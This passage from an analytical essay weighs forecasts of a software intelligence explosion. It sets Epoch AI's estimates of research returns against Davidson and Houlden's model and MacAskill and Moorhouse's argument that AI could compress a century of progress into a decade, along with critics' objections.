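In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the available data isn't good enough to tell whether r is above 1. When they measure research effort by the number of scientific papers, their central estimates are above 1 for language models, image recognition and game-playing AI, but the ranges are wide. An estimate based on OpenAI's computing spending and staff numbers is slightly below 1. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which has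 probably grown more slowly.

Ho and Whitfill are mainly concerned with what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. They give thinking the weight of about a third used earlier for AI research. If thinking can partly replace experiments, the relevant value of r is then only a third as large, which brings all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter at the same step, from 4 to 3. If they had divided it by three, they would have ended with an r of about 0.5. The disagreement is therefore mostly about α, the weight of thinking.

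They also doubt the usual way of counting researchers. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, would achieve very little. But the formula predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress, even within five minutes. Intelligence might contribute far more than the number of researchers, which would raise r. However, AI's intelligence may have grown much more slowly than its efficiency, in which case r would be lower if it measured gains in intelligence.

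According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue for at least several tenfold improvements. The gap is narrower if "explosion" means progress that is still speeding up. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. That is about a 70-fold improvement if the limits are 11 years of progress away, and a tenfold one if they are six years away. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how fast progress would be after that point, which depends on how quickly r continues to fall.

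### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this doesn't require AI to improve its own software at an accelerating rate.

The argument compares human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year, with the amount of research AI can do, which was growing at least 25-fold a year. This was because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power companies had to run it on grew about 2.5-fold a year. AI's contribution starts out small, but once it matches that of all human researchers, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

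MacAskill and Moorhouse then use a standard growth model to estimate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. The model allows for discoveries getting harder and for researchers duplicating one another's work. They conclude that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. By comparison, effort that grows by 4 per cent a year rises about 50-fold in a century. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger, there is no software explosion and AI's research effort grows fivefold a year. That is still a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in their model.

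They accept that experiments and equipment would hold some research back, but give three reasons why this wouldn't prevent a century of progress. Fast fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing experiments and analysing the results. It could also train for far longer than a human lifetime and become expert in many fields at once. To be cautious, they assume these obstacles make the research effort needed ten times greater.

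That allowance may be too small. Suppose the supply of experiments is fixed and extra thinking can partly replace them, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation. A tenfold allowance then roughly corresponds to giving thinking a weight of three-quarters. If the weight is a half, matching the effect of 600 times as much research takes 360,000 times as much thinking, and the conservative scenario provides far more than that. If the weight is a third, it takes about 216 million times as much, and the scenario falls short. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, even the aggressive scenario falls short unless AI speeds up at least 90 per cent of the work. In practice the supply of experiments would grow, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to run many of them, so the forecast also depends on how fast robotics improves.

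One published objection to the forecast is that its comparison of growth rates is unfair, because it includes better computers and methods in the growth of AI research effort but counts only the number of researchers for humans. The objection is reasonable but makes little difference to the result. Even if better tools raised the growth of human research effort from 4 to 10 per cent a year, AI research effort would still grow hundreds of times as fast.

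The same critic argues that the trends could all break together, because investors would spend less on chips if algorithms stopped improving. This objection is stronger, as multiplying several growth rates assumes that each will continue. But the break would have to be drastic to undermine the forecast, since the conservative scenario involves about 16,000 times more growth than the forecast requires.

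The critic also doubted that high test scores meant AI could do real research, and pointed out that AlphaFold was the only example of AI doing a major scientific task. The mathematical results of 2026 have since provided more examples, at least in that one field. The critic's warning that organisations take decades to adopt new technology has held up better. In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that test scores don't necessarily carry over to real work, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at perhaps 40 per cent.

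A more basic difficulty is that more AI researchers don't necessarily create more easy discoveries. In the example with 12,800 discoveries, running more copies of the same AI would use up the stock faster but not enlarge it. Over ten years, the AI would make about 12,700 discoveries and people another 2,000, which equals 74 years of progress at the human pace. Adding copies could raise the total to at most 14,800, short of the 20,000 needed for a century of progress. The standard growth model has no such ceiling, because it assumes that enough extra effort will always produce more discoveries.

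But a little renewal would fill the gap. If every ten discoveries brought just over three new ones within the AI's reach, the same AI would complete the century within the decade. Progress would still slow afterwards, because m would be far below 1. A century in a decade is therefore a much weaker claim than a lasting acceleration, and it could be true even if the sceptics are right that r is below 1.
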